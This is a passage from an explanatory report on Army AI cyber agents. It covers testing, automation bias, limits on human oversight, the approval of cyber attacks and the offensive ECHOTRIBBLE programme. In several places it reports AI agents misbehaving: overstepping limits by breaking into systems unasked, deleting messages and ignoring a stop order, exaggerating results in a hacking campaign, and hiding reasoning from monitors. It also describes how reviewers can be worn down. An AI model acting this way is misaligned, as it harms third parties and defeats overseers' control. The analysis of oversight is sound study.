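An update raises the same problem. A warrant officer who qualified in 2023 has changed only gradually since then, and colleagues would probably notice a sudden decline, but a new version of a model can replace the old one overnight under the same name and in the same work role. The qualification record should therefore identify the exact version of everything the agent uses, and staff should repeat the tests whenever any of it changes. Even an unchanged agent needs retesting, because the network changes. Eubank told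 the August conference that today's network "will not be the network you see in 90 days", according to Southwest Ledger's *Army leaders discuss human-machine teams, artificial intelligence-enabled agents* (2026).

The number of tests matters more for an agent than for a person. Suppose the depot's agent gets all 300 independent test cases right. An agent with a 1% error rate would still have about a 5% chance of doing this, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. In general, *n* cases without a mistake show with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*, which here is 1%.

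Training an agent to "the same standard" as a person permits many more mistakes in total, because the agent examines many more cases. At a 1% error rate, a human analyst who examines 30 cases a day makes a mistake about every three days, while an agent that examines 10,000 cases a day makes 100 mistakes a day. To show that the agent makes no more mistakes per day than the analyst, the task force would need to test it on about 100,000 cases without an error. An agent could work through that many, but somebody would have to write them and know the right answers, and the cases would have to resemble real attacks, which are rare.

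### Can identical agents fail together?

Suppose three analysts examine every case separately and each misses 10% of intrusions. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three miss the same intrusion only once in 1,000 times (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they are copies of one agent with the same instructions and evidence, all three may miss it nearly one time in ten, in which case the second and third copies add expense but catch few additional intrusions.

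Real teams fall in between. Analysts who took the same course share some blind spots, and copies of an agent do not always give the same answer, because language models choose their words partly at random. Using different models helps less than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

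Different instructions can make copies of the same model more useful to each other, as they did in AIDA, where one agent challenged another's verdict. A cyber protection team of agents with different roles could benefit similarly if the network analyst examines different evidence from the host analyst instead of only reading the host analyst's summary.

Shared weaknesses are more dangerous when an enemy can exploit them. An intruder who finds a filename or login pattern that one agent always dismisses can use it wherever a copy is on duty, perhaps against all 17 elements on the same night, whereas getting past one tired analyst at the depot teaches the intruder little about the next base. A commander may therefore want to keep some human hunters on each important network even if the agents are better on average, because the people are likely to miss different things.

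### Six months of work in two days

Eubank said in October that an AI agent could do in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. Ceder reports this without naming the task or describing how anyone compared the results, so the comparison is the commander's statement rather than a measurement.

The comparison between six months and two days may well be accurate for some tasks. A machine can search a very large set of records for a pattern much faster than a person can. Roman gives an earlier example in which AI tools helped a task force find an enemy's hidden control servers in a few minutes, when traditional methods would have taken days. But an officer rarely works full-time on one analysis for six months. Some of that time may have gone to meetings, other duties and waiting for access to data, and the two days may not include the weeks that engineers spent preparing the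 agent.

The time people spend checking the result also counts. Six months is about 125 working days. If an agent needs two days and an analyst then needs ten to verify its findings, the whole job takes 12 days, which is about ten times faster rather than sixty. That would still be a very large improvement, but the analyst's checking would take up most of the remaining time.

If the claim is right, a daily check-in would also involve reviewing far more work than it does with a human recruit. An agent that does six months of an officer's work in two days does about three months of it between check-ins.

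### New requirements for people

The department is also making AI training mandatory for its whole cybersecurity workforce, Vincent reported in November 2026. Mark Gorak, the official who announced it, said every cybersecurity role would have AI "as a fundamental requirement in training", but did not say what the training would contain. Army Cyber Command had planned its own "rigorous" training event for September to teach staff what AI can and cannot do and how to control it.

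Gorak would also let candidates use AI in the timed hiring tests he wants to introduce, and suggested that they could not finish in 30 minutes without it. Allowing AI makes the test realistic, since candidates will have it at work, but the test then measures what a candidate and an AI system can do together. A candidate who could not have found the intruder alone may pass because the AI found it, and might be unable to tell when the AI is wrong. A second, shorter test without AI would show what candidates can do on their own.

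Senior officers say that AI will support people, not replace them. In MilitarySpot's *Army leaders say AI empowers commanders*, Major General McPhail, who runs the Army's networks, says that critical thinking remains a human job and warns that "we can't be over-reliant" on AI. Agents could also relieve the staff shortage. But analysts learn to think critically about alerts by looking at many ordinary ones, and the Army is giving that work to agents first. Garrett welcomes soldiers spending less time sifting through data, but an analyst who has never sifted through the depot's logs may not recognize normal activity for a Sunday.

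### Do people lose skills when AI does the work?

The measurements below come from medicine, programming and aviation, because the Army has published none for its cyber staff. They concern the risk that experienced people lose a skill they no longer use, and the separate risk that beginners never acquire it.

A Polish study found evidence that doctors become worse at spotting growths without AI after they start using it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 19 experienced doctors at four centres that had started using AI to point out possible growths during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational,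 so differences between the patients or a heavier workload might explain part of the fall. But the finding is relevant to cyber teams because analysts, like these doctors, have to notice something small in a long stream of mostly normal material.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an experiment in which 52 programmers, most of them junior, completed tasks with a software library they had never used. Half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, taken without AI, the group that had used the assistant averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The AI users did not complete the tasks significantly faster. Those who asked the assistant to explain ideas did better on the quiz than those who had it write the code. The experiment measured what people learned that day, not how their skills developed over a career.

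Older research on airline pilots suggests which skills are most at risk from automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator at varying levels of automation. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even when they seldom practised it. They had more trouble with mental work, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. The equivalent for a cyber analyst would be remembering how to write a search but losing track of what the intruder is doing.

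These results make it reasonable to worry that cyber analysts will lose their skills, though they don't show that this will happen. They also suggest that mandatory AI training could fail to prevent the loss if it only teaches people to use the tools. The department requires qualified staff to complete 20 hours of professional development a year, about 1% of their working time, which is unlikely to make up for practice they no longer get at work.

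Some of the AI tools could help people learn. GHOSTCREW, which Roman describes, suggests attack paths to the Army's red teams so that junior operators can draw on the knowledge of veterans. Junior operators may learn much faster if they write down a plan first and then compare it with the tool's suggestion than if they simply follow the suggestion.

The command could also reserve some work for beginners. At the depot's service provider, new analysts might investigate one alert in 20 without help and see the agent's answer only after recording their own. This would take longer, but they would get practice, and each disagreement would show the provider where either the analyst or the agent needed to improve.

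## Can people supervise AI that works faster than they do?

Supervising an agent that does months of work between check-ins is a staffing problem. Suppose the agents at the depot's service provider propose 1,200 actions an hour, and each of the six people on shift needs two minutes to check one. Each person can check 30 an hour, so the team can check 180, or 15%. Checking every action would take 40 people, which is unrealistic for a workforce that is already short thousands of people.

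### What to do with the other 85%

The provider could slow the agents to 180 actions an hour so that a person could approve every action, but the agents would then do less than a sixth of the work they could. If they kept proposing actions at full speed and waited for approval, 8,160 actions would be in the queue after an eight-hour shift, and the team would need another 45 hours to clear them. Attackers have less reason to wait for approval. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and found that offensive agents had more autonomy than defensive ones, which often needed a person's approval.

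Another option is to let the agents act and check a random 15% of the actions afterwards. If 1% are wrong, the agents make 12 mistakes an hour, and about two fall in the sample. Reviewers can use the sample to estimate how often the agents go wrong, but checking afterwards does little to prevent any particular mistake, because the server is already offline when the reviewer sees it.

The team could also check only grave actions. If one action in 20 could halt deliveries or destroy evidence, the reviewers would receive 60 an hour and could spend six minutes on each. But somebody would have to define "grave", and the software would have to recognise grave actions. The other 1,140 actions an hour would go unchecked, probably including decisions to close alerts.

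Finally, the six people could approve every action, spending 18 seconds on each. If a careful reviewer spots 90% of the mistakes they look at, carefully checking 15% of the actions catches 13.5% of all mistakes. A glance at every action might catch more than that if the mistakes are absurd ones, such as switching off a whole base's network. It would catch few subtle mistakes, yet all 1,200 actions would be recorded as approved by a person.

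*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited. It compares a safeguard that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500. By the 300th harmless request, the second reviewer is tired and used to clicking "approve", so a malicious request later in the day gets through. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this *oversight saturation* and warns that it can set in unnoticed long before anything visibly fails.

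People sometimes stop checking what AI agents ask to do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents that had access to people's files. In 80 of the reports, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31 of them, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files, so reading it carefully would not have helped much. Because the paper covers only reports of trouble, it does not show how often automatic approval goes wrong.

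*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic suggesting that more experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often, so they may be supervising differently rather than less. It also cites a warning from Google DeepMind about attacks designed to wear reviewers down. For example, an intruder on the depot's network might trigger several hundred harmless requests before a harmful one.

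### Do analysts notice when the AI is wrong?

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. A person may follow wrong advice, or may fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. Nobody appears to have published an experiment on automation bias in a military cyber unit. The nearest evidence comes from civilian security analysts and officer cadets doing a different task.

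*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports the best experiment on analysts. It tested a Microsoft agent that judges whether emails reported by staff are *phishing*, meaning messages that try to trick people into giving up passwords or opening malicious files. Bono randomly assigned 167 professional analysts to three groups, each of which judged 25 real emails. One group worked without the agent, and another saw its verdicts and reasons. The third received the emails in the agent's order of priority but did not know an agent was involved.

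The agent had judged all the original emails correctly, so the researchers created mistakes for the analysts to find. They gave some malicious emails a "harmless" verdict and some harmless emails a "malicious" one, each with a plausible explanation. They told the analysts who saw the verdicts that about 80% of the "malicious" verdicts and 95% of the "harmless" ones were correct.

| Agent's verdict | What the table counts | Without the agent | With its verdicts |
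|---|---|---|---|
| "Harmless", wrongly | Analysts who missed the malicious email | 17% | 46% |
| "Harmless", correctly | Analysts who also judged it harmless | 65% | 86% |
| "Malicious", wrongly | Analysts who also judged it malicious | 48% | 54% |
| "Malicious", correctly | Analysts who also judged it malicious | 82% | 88% |

Only the differences in the first two rows are statistically significant. Analysts with the agent spent about 50% longer on malicious emails than the group without it, and they did not simply approve its "malicious" verdicts, but they were less careful when it labeled an email harmless.

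This reliance is hard to notice because it improved the analysts' overall results. Suppose the agent calls 100 emails harmless and is right about 95 of them. At these rates, analysts would judge about 84 of the 100 correctly with the agent and 66 without it, but they would miss about two of the five malicious emails instead of one. An operations centre that measured only overall accuracy would see a large improvement and overlook the additional missed email.

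Microsoft's product already closes emails it judges harmless without showing them to anyone. Bono defends this by arguing that analysts would mostly agree with the agent. But analysts who saw a wrong "harmless" verdict still caught 54% of the malicious emails, and analysts without the agent caught 83%, while closing these emails automatically catches none. An operations centre could therefore have analysts judge a sample of the emails the agent considers harmless before showing them its verdict.

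The trial also shows why an employer might prefer not to have analysts review emails the agent labels harmless. Analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, and 83% of that gain came from not reading those emails. Bono works for Microsoft, and each analyst saw only one email wrongly labeled harmless, but the trial is stronger evidence than most because it randomly assigned professional analysts.

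*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) provides the closest military evidence. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, had a few seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, described as coming from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 members of the public of similar age and education who had done the same task in 2022.

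On the easier pictures, counting trials in which the AI's advice was right, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on its advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. Military training may explain the difference, but the cadets also knew more about AI and had done much better in the practice rounds. The experiment could not test whether the cadets would overlook a threat that the AI did not mention, which is the more likely mistake for an analyst whose agent closes alerts.

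Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. However, they counted anyone who did not change their answer as rejecting the advice. Judging by the number of trials, this probably includes people whose first answer already agreed with the AI, so the figure is a poor measure of how often cadets ignore good advice.

### Would better explanations help?

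According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, automation bias seems to vary with the task, the screen design and whether people are held accountable for their decisions. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) tested screen design by having 12 security analysts and 12 students judge simulated alerts with four kinds of explanation.

| What accompanied the AI's recommendation | Correct judgements | Average time |
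|---|---|---|
| A bar showing its confidence | 65% | 18.4 seconds |
| A short written reason | 71% | 16.7 seconds |
| What would have changed its verdict | 78% | 21.2 seconds |
| The bar, with a written reason on request | 82% | 19.1 seconds |

The combined version raised accuracy considerably and took less than a second longer than the bar alone. The written reason was quickest, but novices sometimes accepted it uncritically. Participants spent about as long on each alert as the depot's reviewers would have if they approved everything, and they still misjudged between 18% and 35% of them. The study was small, and its author works for the security company Palo Alto Networks. Nobody judged alerts without AI, so the study shows which explanation worked best but not whether any of them improved on unaided work.

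*Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025) found a similar risk among people who were not professional analysts. Thirty-four people judged emails and 24 judged records of network traffic, both with and without an AI assistant. With the assistant, they raised fewer false alarms about emails and missed fewer intrusions in the traffic. But they accepted its suggestions more readily when it sounded confident, whether or not it was right. Each person judged only two or three examples with help, and the models are now old, so the results are a poor guide to how much current tools would help.

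Over-reliance on AI was a central concern among the 25 security practitioners interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026). An AI's explanations help less if they leave out how it reached its answer. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

### Can human review make detection worse?

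Reviewers make mistakes of their own, and a tired or hurried analyst may reject a correct alert. Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, model what happens when analysts review a share *r* of the alerts that AI raises and the system acts on the rest by itself. With simpler letters than theirs, the two main equations are:

*D* = *A* × (*r* × *d* + 1 − *r*)

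*F* = *B* × (*r* × *f* + 1 − *r*)

*D* is the probability that the system acts on a real attack, *A* is the probability that the AI flags the attack, and *d* is the probability that an analyst who reviews it recognises it. In the second equation, *F* is the probability that the system acts on a harmless event, *B* is the probability that the AI flags the event, and *f* is the probability that an analyst wrongly confirms it.

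Aljumaily and colleagues set *A* at 0.984, *d* at 0.90, *B* at 0.143 and *f* at 0.05, and calculated the results for different amounts of review.

| Share of alerts reviewed | Real attacks acted on | Harmless events acted on |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 97.1% | 12.6% |
| 25% | 95.9% | 10.9% |
| 100% | 88.5% | 0.7% |

In this model, having analysts review more of the AI's alerts removes nearly all the false alarms but also loses real attacks. Analysts can only confirm or reject what the AI has flagged, so they never find an attack it missed, and they reject one in ten of the real attacks they see. A shortage of analysts therefore raises detection, because they have fewer chances to reject a correct alert.

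These two equations don't by themselves support the paper's conclusion that the best amount of review lies somewhere between none and all. Both are linear, so each additional review removes the same number of false alarms and loses the same number of attacks as the one before. If the first review is worth doing, it is therefore best to review everything.

In the simulation, one event in 50 is an attack. At that rate, full review prevents about 68 mistaken actions for every real attack the analysts reject. Ignoring the analysts' time, the provider should review everything if a missed attack does less than about 68 times as much harm as a mistaken action, and nothing if it does more. Attacks are usually much rarer than one event in 50, which favours review.

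Under more realistic assumptions, it is best for analysts to review some alerts but not all. If they start with the most doubtful alerts, their early reviews remove many false alarms, while in the last ones they mostly second-guess alerts that are almost certainly right. If analysts tire, *d* falls as they review more. The model leaves out both effects and assumes that every automatic action works. Aljumaily and colleagues acknowledge all three limitations.

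They tested the model only in a simulation with illustrative numbers, not in a working operations centre. Their value for *d* may be too high. Bono's analysts recognised 79% of the malicious emails without the agent, and at that rate full review would reduce detection to about 78%. A provider should therefore measure how often its reviewers are right before it adds another round of approval.

### Does distrust keep agents out of use?

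Dotterrer and colleagues, who work at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, see supervision as part of a larger problem that they call the *control deficit*. This is a widening gap between what agents can do and people's ability to use them responsibly. They argue that it sustains itself in a cycle:

1. Agents are unreliable, hard to understand and open to manipulation, so operators don't trust them.
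2. Organisations that don't trust agents delay using them.
3. Without experience of using them, nobody can write sound rules, and the rules that do appear are too strict or too loose.
4. Enemies adopt the same technology anyway, which puts pressure on defenders to use agents before anyone has solved the first problem.

The argument is based on three months of weekly discussions among the researchers, published studies, and advice from unnamed experts. It is the opinion of people who know military cyber work, but they did not measure how strongly one step leads to the next.

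Agents already in service are evidence against the second step. Army Cyber Command has teams of agents searching its live network every day, and Microsoft's product closes emails without review. Dotterrer and colleagues themselves conclude that agents are already part of cyber operations. The fourth step fits events better, since Army leaders justify their agents by citing the speed of enemy attacks. The greater danger now is that agents enter service before there are suitable rules for them, and the Army's acting chief information officer has said that its policies don't suit agents.

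The third step is more convincing, because rules need to be based on experience. But an organisation can gain that experience before it trusts an agent with anything serious. In the university operations centre that Banstola and colleagues studied, two researchers working as analysts used the agent first and offered it to experienced colleagues only once they were comfortable relying on it themselves. Because the agent's tools were read-only, a failed run did no harm beyond a wasted investigation. Analysts could also rewrite its instructions to suit their own methods, and those who did more to shape its behaviour grew more comfortable relying on it.

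However, people can be comfortable with an agent without having good reason to trust it. Bono's analysts relied on their agent and missed more of the attacks that it missed. People should trust an agent as much as its record justifies. The cadets came closer to this, since they changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when told that the source of the advice had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when told that it was still in testing. Operators need similar information about an agent, so somebody has to record its mistakes and show them to the people who use it.

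Dotterrer and colleagues recognise the problem of the 1,200 actions. If people verify every action, they lose the benefit of autonomy, but if they verify too few, mistakes build up unseen. They suggest research into agents that flag decisions they are unsure about. In *Agentic AI for Cybersecurity*, Kojukhov and Bovshover (2026) propose such a system. It acts, waits for more evidence or calls in a person, depending on how uncertain it is and how much its component agents disagree. They tested it only on standard datasets. Such a system would help with doubtful cases, but it would not alert anyone to mistakes it made confidently.

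### Deciding the limits beforehand

People can also supervise an agent by deciding in advance what it may do. In *Losing the Loop*, an essay from the US National Defense University, Annett and Giordano (2026) argue that human judgement moves into design and authorisation as systems become more autonomous. They consider passive monitoring insufficient. For systems that carry out limited tasks under supervision, they want fixed points at which a person must intervene and reviews that staff cannot skip. For the most autonomous systems, they call for testing before deployment, limits set in doctrine, and control by the institution as a whole. They have not tested this proposal.

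At the depot, a commander might issue an order letting the agent disable ordinary users' accounts at the 12% threshold, up to 20 an hour. The order could also forbid it to delete anything or act on the scheduling server, and require the duty officer's approval before it isolates any other machine. The commander would then decide once about each kind of action instead of hundreds of times about individual actions.

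An experiment on civilian software shows how human supervision of AI can fail. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the task, for example by reading private messages. One group decided whether to approve each action. Another decided only on actions that an AI reviewer referred to them. The third chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four kinds of action.

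People who set rules blocked only 40% of the seven actions, compared with 60% for people who decided every action. The main reason was that people chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, which left the decision for later. When the assistant asked, they approved two-thirds of the actions that went beyond the task. Where they had chosen "never", the system blocked every action the rule covered. The participants were lay people doing everyday tasks, and Yan did not randomly assign everyone in the rules group. But a commander who answers "ask" to everything would also send all 1,200 actions back to the six reviewers.

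Separate software also needs to enforce the limits. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. The commander's order should therefore take effect through a policy enforcement point, which can refuse the agent's commands whatever the agent has concluded.

Turning the order into technical settings introduces mistakes too. "Never delete anything" works only if the software correctly identifies the tools that can delete. Yan built a program that used an AI model to sort tools by their effects, and simulated a ban on each kind of action. The bans missed 14% of the tools they should have blocked. Referring uncertain cases to a person reduced this only to 11%, because the program had not marked most of its mistakes as uncertain. For actions with serious consequences,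 staff would do better to list the few commands an agent may use and block the rest, so that a tool nobody has classified stays blocked.

Somebody must also test the limits before the agent goes live, including against combinations of actions that are harmless individually. The agent might obey every rule about single accounts and still disable the accounts of everyone who can approve an urgent delivery. Like the agent's other approvals, the order needs regular retesting and an expiry date.

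Reviewers are still needed, but the limits make their job manageable. Suppose that each hour the limits allow 1,080 of the 1,200 actions, block 60 and refer 60 to a person. Four reviewers could spend four minutes on each referred action while the other two checked 60 of the allowed ones. If 1% of the allowed actions were wrong, those two would come across a mistake roughly every two hours. They should then consider changing the limit that allowed it, since the agent may otherwise repeat the mistake all night. They also need the authority to use the kill switch without first finding the commander.

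The provider can check whether the reviewers are still paying attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends planting known errors in an agent's output and recording who catches them. If the reviewers catch 19 out of 20 at the start of a shift and 12 out of 20 at the end, the shift is too long or the reviewers are getting too many requests. The system must discard a planted request even if somebody approves it, or the test itself could take a server offline.

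The paper also recommends moving people between tasks, having them practise regularly without AI, and choosing reviewers who do not benefit from an approval. The depot's supply officer, for example, has a reason to approve whatever keeps the trucks moving, so the officer should advise the reviewer but not approve the action.

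## Who decides when AI carries out an attack?

The reviewers at the depot's service provider approve actions on the Army's network, but neither they nor the depot's commander may approve an attack on the foreign computer the intruder logged in from. Armed forces keep that decision at a higher level and normally decide the details before the attack begins. An AI agent that chooses its own path through a network would decide some of those details during the attack.

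### How people approve a cyber attack

Suppose the United States is at war, and a commander wants to disable the server an enemy brigade uses to schedule fuel deliveries. The server should stay down for 12 hours while American forces begin an offensive.

The commander first needs legal authority. US law lets the Secretary of Defense conduct cyber operations, including secret ones, with the proper authorisation. Under President Obama, an operation likely to have significant consequences needed the president's approval. A 2018 presidential memorandum, NSPM-13, allowed the president to delegate more of these decisions to the Secretary of Defense so that forces could act faster. The memorandum is secret, so outsiders cannot tell exactly how far down the chain of command the authority now extends.

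Staff then review the target. They check the intelligence to confirm that the server schedules the brigade's fuel, and then consider whether disabling it would be lawful and serve the commander's aims. They also check the server against a no-strike list, which includes hospitals, schools and places of worship, and a list of targets that forces may attack only under certain conditions. In cyber operations, they also ask whether disabling the server would end useful spying on it.

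The *rules of engagement* are orders that set out when, where and how military units may use force. They can require a more senior commander to approve some effects. For example, operators might have permission to take the fuel server offline but need that commander's approval before destroying its data.

The final approval covers a particular target, effect, tool and period, and usually the route to the target. A human operator who finds an unexpected machine along the way can stop and ask whether the approval covers it. As a later check, US law requires the Secretary of Defense to tell Congress about certain sensitive operations within 48 hours after they take place.

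In the UK, the National Cyber Force needs approval from ministers, and judges and Parliament oversee it. NATO has no offensive cyber force of its own. Member states can offer their capabilities for a NATO operation, but each keeps control of what it offers, so a British AI agent would still need British approval.

### Where defence enters someone else's network

An armed force may also want to defend itself by acting on someone else's network without permission. Doctrine calls this a response action. The steps the depot's defenders might consider after the strange login show where internal defence ends.

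| Step | Where it takes effect | Whose approval it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Disabling the clerk's account | The depot's server | The depot's commander or the service provider |
| Blocking the intruder's address | The Army's firewall | The same, although the block may cut off innocent people who share the address |
| Removing the intruder's program from the foreign computer with the owner's help | The owner's network | The owner's |
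| Removing the program without asking | The owner's network | A military order for a response action |
| Disabling the foreign computer | The owner's network | A military order for a response action |

The last two steps are meant as defense, but the computer's owner would have good reason to see them as an attack. That owner may be a dental practice that knows nothing about the intruder. An agent that can trace the login and disable the computer could go from the first row to the last in seconds.

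Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026), in *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, consider how to govern defensive systems that act before anyone can authorise them. They wrote for operators of critical infrastructure such as power grids, where a system may have to isolate a substation within milliseconds to stop failures from spreading. Isolating it might also disrupt a grid across the border. They propose four principles:

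1. Policy rules limit what the system may do by itself. Its operators write an *autonomy envelope*, which lists the actions it may take, the equipment it must never alter, how long its actions may last and what it does if its sensors fail.
2. The system hands over to a person when an action passes an *escalation threshold*. Effects on another organisation's network are one trigger, and so are widening a block and using deception.
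3. Outsiders can audit its decisions. Protected logs connect each event to the evidence, the assessment and the action, and identify the version of the model and the policy.
4. Operators coordinate across borders. They notify neighbours whom an action may affect, and agree on terms and channels of communication beforehand.

They express the second principle as a rule. The system must escalate and restrict its own actions if:

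*t* > *T*, or confidence < τ<sub>C</sub>, or risk > τ<sub>R</sub>, or externality > τ<sub>X</sub>

Here *t* is presumably the time the system has been acting alone, and *T* is the limit on that time. Each τ is a threshold that people set in advance, and *externality* means the effect on others. Under the earlier rule for acting without asking, a high enough probability of a real attack could justify almost any action. Because this rule joins its conditions with "or", the system must still ask a person if the effects would reach too far into someone else's network, even when the probability of a real attack is 99%.

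For response actions, an armed force should set τ<sub>X</sub> at zero, so that the agent always stops at the edge of its own network. This usually delays the defense very little, because the depot can isolate its server while someone with the right authority decides what to do about the foreign computer. The exception is an attack that defenders cannot stop from inside their own network, such as a flood of traffic that fills the depot's connection before it reaches any Army equipment. A senior commander could approve a narrow response to such an attack in advance.

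The edge of the network can be hard for software to recognise, though. The DODIN includes rented space in commercial clouds, where isolating a shared machine might affect another customer. Yazdinejad and colleagues give no values for their thresholds and illustrate them only with an invented incident. Their fourth principle also works better with allies than with enemies, since a commander who notifies the owner of a hostile server reveals the operation. The other three principles would work in secret, provided the auditors had security clearance.

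### What AI attackers have done

In November 2025 Anthropic reported a hacking campaign that it had detected that September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. It said the attackers used Claude to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

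That percentage measures how much of the work the group automated, not how much authority it gave up. Its operators still made some of the most serious decisions. They chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each campaign, for example to approve moving from studying a network to breaking into it, and to decide what data to take. They could not have followed everything in between, because at the peak Claude was making thousands of requests, often several a second.

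Claude also exaggerated its results, sometimes reporting stolen passwords that did not work. In a military operation, a false report could be as dangerous as a failed attack. If an agent wrongly reported that the enemy's fuel server was down, the commander might send troops forward because of it.

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over its hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. The network was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in, so both models had to do original security research. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never taken over the network.

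The institute ran the test with the models' safeguards switched off and no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The people watching an enemy's military network might notice an attack and change the network while it was under way. The result is strong evidence that AI can move through a well-protected network on its own, but weaker evidence that it can do so unnoticed.

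Attackers already use AI widely outside the laboratory. *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) reports that CISA, the US civilian cyber defence agency, has issued warnings much like the NCSC's, as have authorities in Switzerland, Italy and Germany. They warn that familiar attacks now move faster and reach further.

An armed force has to care whether an attack reaches further than intended, which a criminal may not. Success in the campaign and the test meant getting in, so neither shows whether an agent can leave a neighbouring network alone. Recent accidents are not encouraging. Markovic (2026), in *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks*, reports that in the preceding months, agents with no instruction to attack anything had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face and Australian government computers.

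### ECHOTRIBBLE

The US Army wants AI agents designed to carry out attacks. Biddle (2026), in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*, drew on documents that the Army had circulated to possible contractors to reveal details of a programme codenamed ECHOTRIBBLE. Army Cyber Command is developing it with its own technology centre and the Cyber Fusion Innovation Center, a non-profit organisation in Augusta, Georgia.

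According to a document answering contractors' questions, the programme is "primarily focused" on offensive missions. The agents would move through a network on their own and "neutralize" targets, which could mean disabling them permanently or temporarily, or deleting them. Markovic adds that the agents should communicate with the Army as little as possible and destroy themselves when they have finished, ideally before the victim notices. Operators could give the agents initial triggers that determine what to attack and where.

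In *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE*, Stanciuc (2026) found slides from a meeting with companies on 24 June. In one example, the software starts on a laptop, looks for other devices connected nearby and produces versions of itself that can run on an iPad, a desktop Mac and a Windows PC. Companies submitted 65 white papers. Five companies presented their ideas in October, and on 8 October the organisers chose one, which they have not named.

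According to the slides, a prototype was due about 23 November, roughly six months after work was to start. The organisers chose a company only in October and still had to write a contract, so six months of work would last until at least April 2027. Nobody outside the programme seems to know whether a working tool exists.

In April 2026, six months before these reports, Brigadier General Reid Novotny, Cyber Command's chief AI officer, gave Axios an assurance that seems to conflict with the programme. Army Cyber Command is the Army's part of Cyber Command, so the two statements should describe the same policy.

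| | ECHOTRIBBLE documents | Novotny |
|---|---|---|
| Human supervision | The tool "must operate with minimal human oversight" | "We would never unleash a human-out-of-the-loop tool" |
| Choice of targets | Operators can set triggers, and the software finds other devices by itself | Staff know beforehand about places such as hospitals and schools |
| Checks | Not described | Staff "prove it out", making sure that the model does what they say |
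| Contact after launch | As little as possible | Not mentioned |

The two statements are compatible if "in the loop" means only that a person selected the target and approved the launch, as with a "fire and forget" missile. An agent that attacks one server named by its operator would meet that definition, but one that copies itself onto whatever devices it finds does not, since nobody selected the iPad as a target. Under the definition used for the depot's agents, people would be out of the loop once ECHOTRIBBLE stopped reporting back.

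Novotny may also have been ruling out only a careless release, not a planned one with little supervision, since he finished the sentence by imagining someone saying "Oops, we just turned something on". Cyber Command was testing several levels of human oversight at the time. He was answering a journalist, and a later commander would not have to follow what he said.

The agent must operate with little contact because every message it sends may reveal it, and some enemy networks have no outside connection. But this takes away the operator's chance to stop and ask questions. Experts who spoke to Biddle warned that an agent might pass through a water utility or a small business on its way to the target. If the approval covered only the enemy's network, the agent would have to recognise that it was outside that network and stop by itself.

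David Krueger, a machine-learning professor who founded an organisation campaigning for a moratorium on AI development, told Biddle that giving autonomous AI a mandate to neutralise threats is "incredibly dangerous". He pointed to AI systems that had knowingly attacked the wrong targets. Those cases are a good reason to doubt that instructions alone would keep an agent on target, but they are a weaker objection to an agent whose access is technically limited to a few named machines. The published requirements do not specify which kind the Army will get.

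### The directive that leaves out cyber weapons

A new physical autonomous weapon would normally have to pass a special review. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to approve the weapon before formal development, and a similar group to approve it again before it enters service. Testers must show that it works against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must also finish its task within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask an operator.

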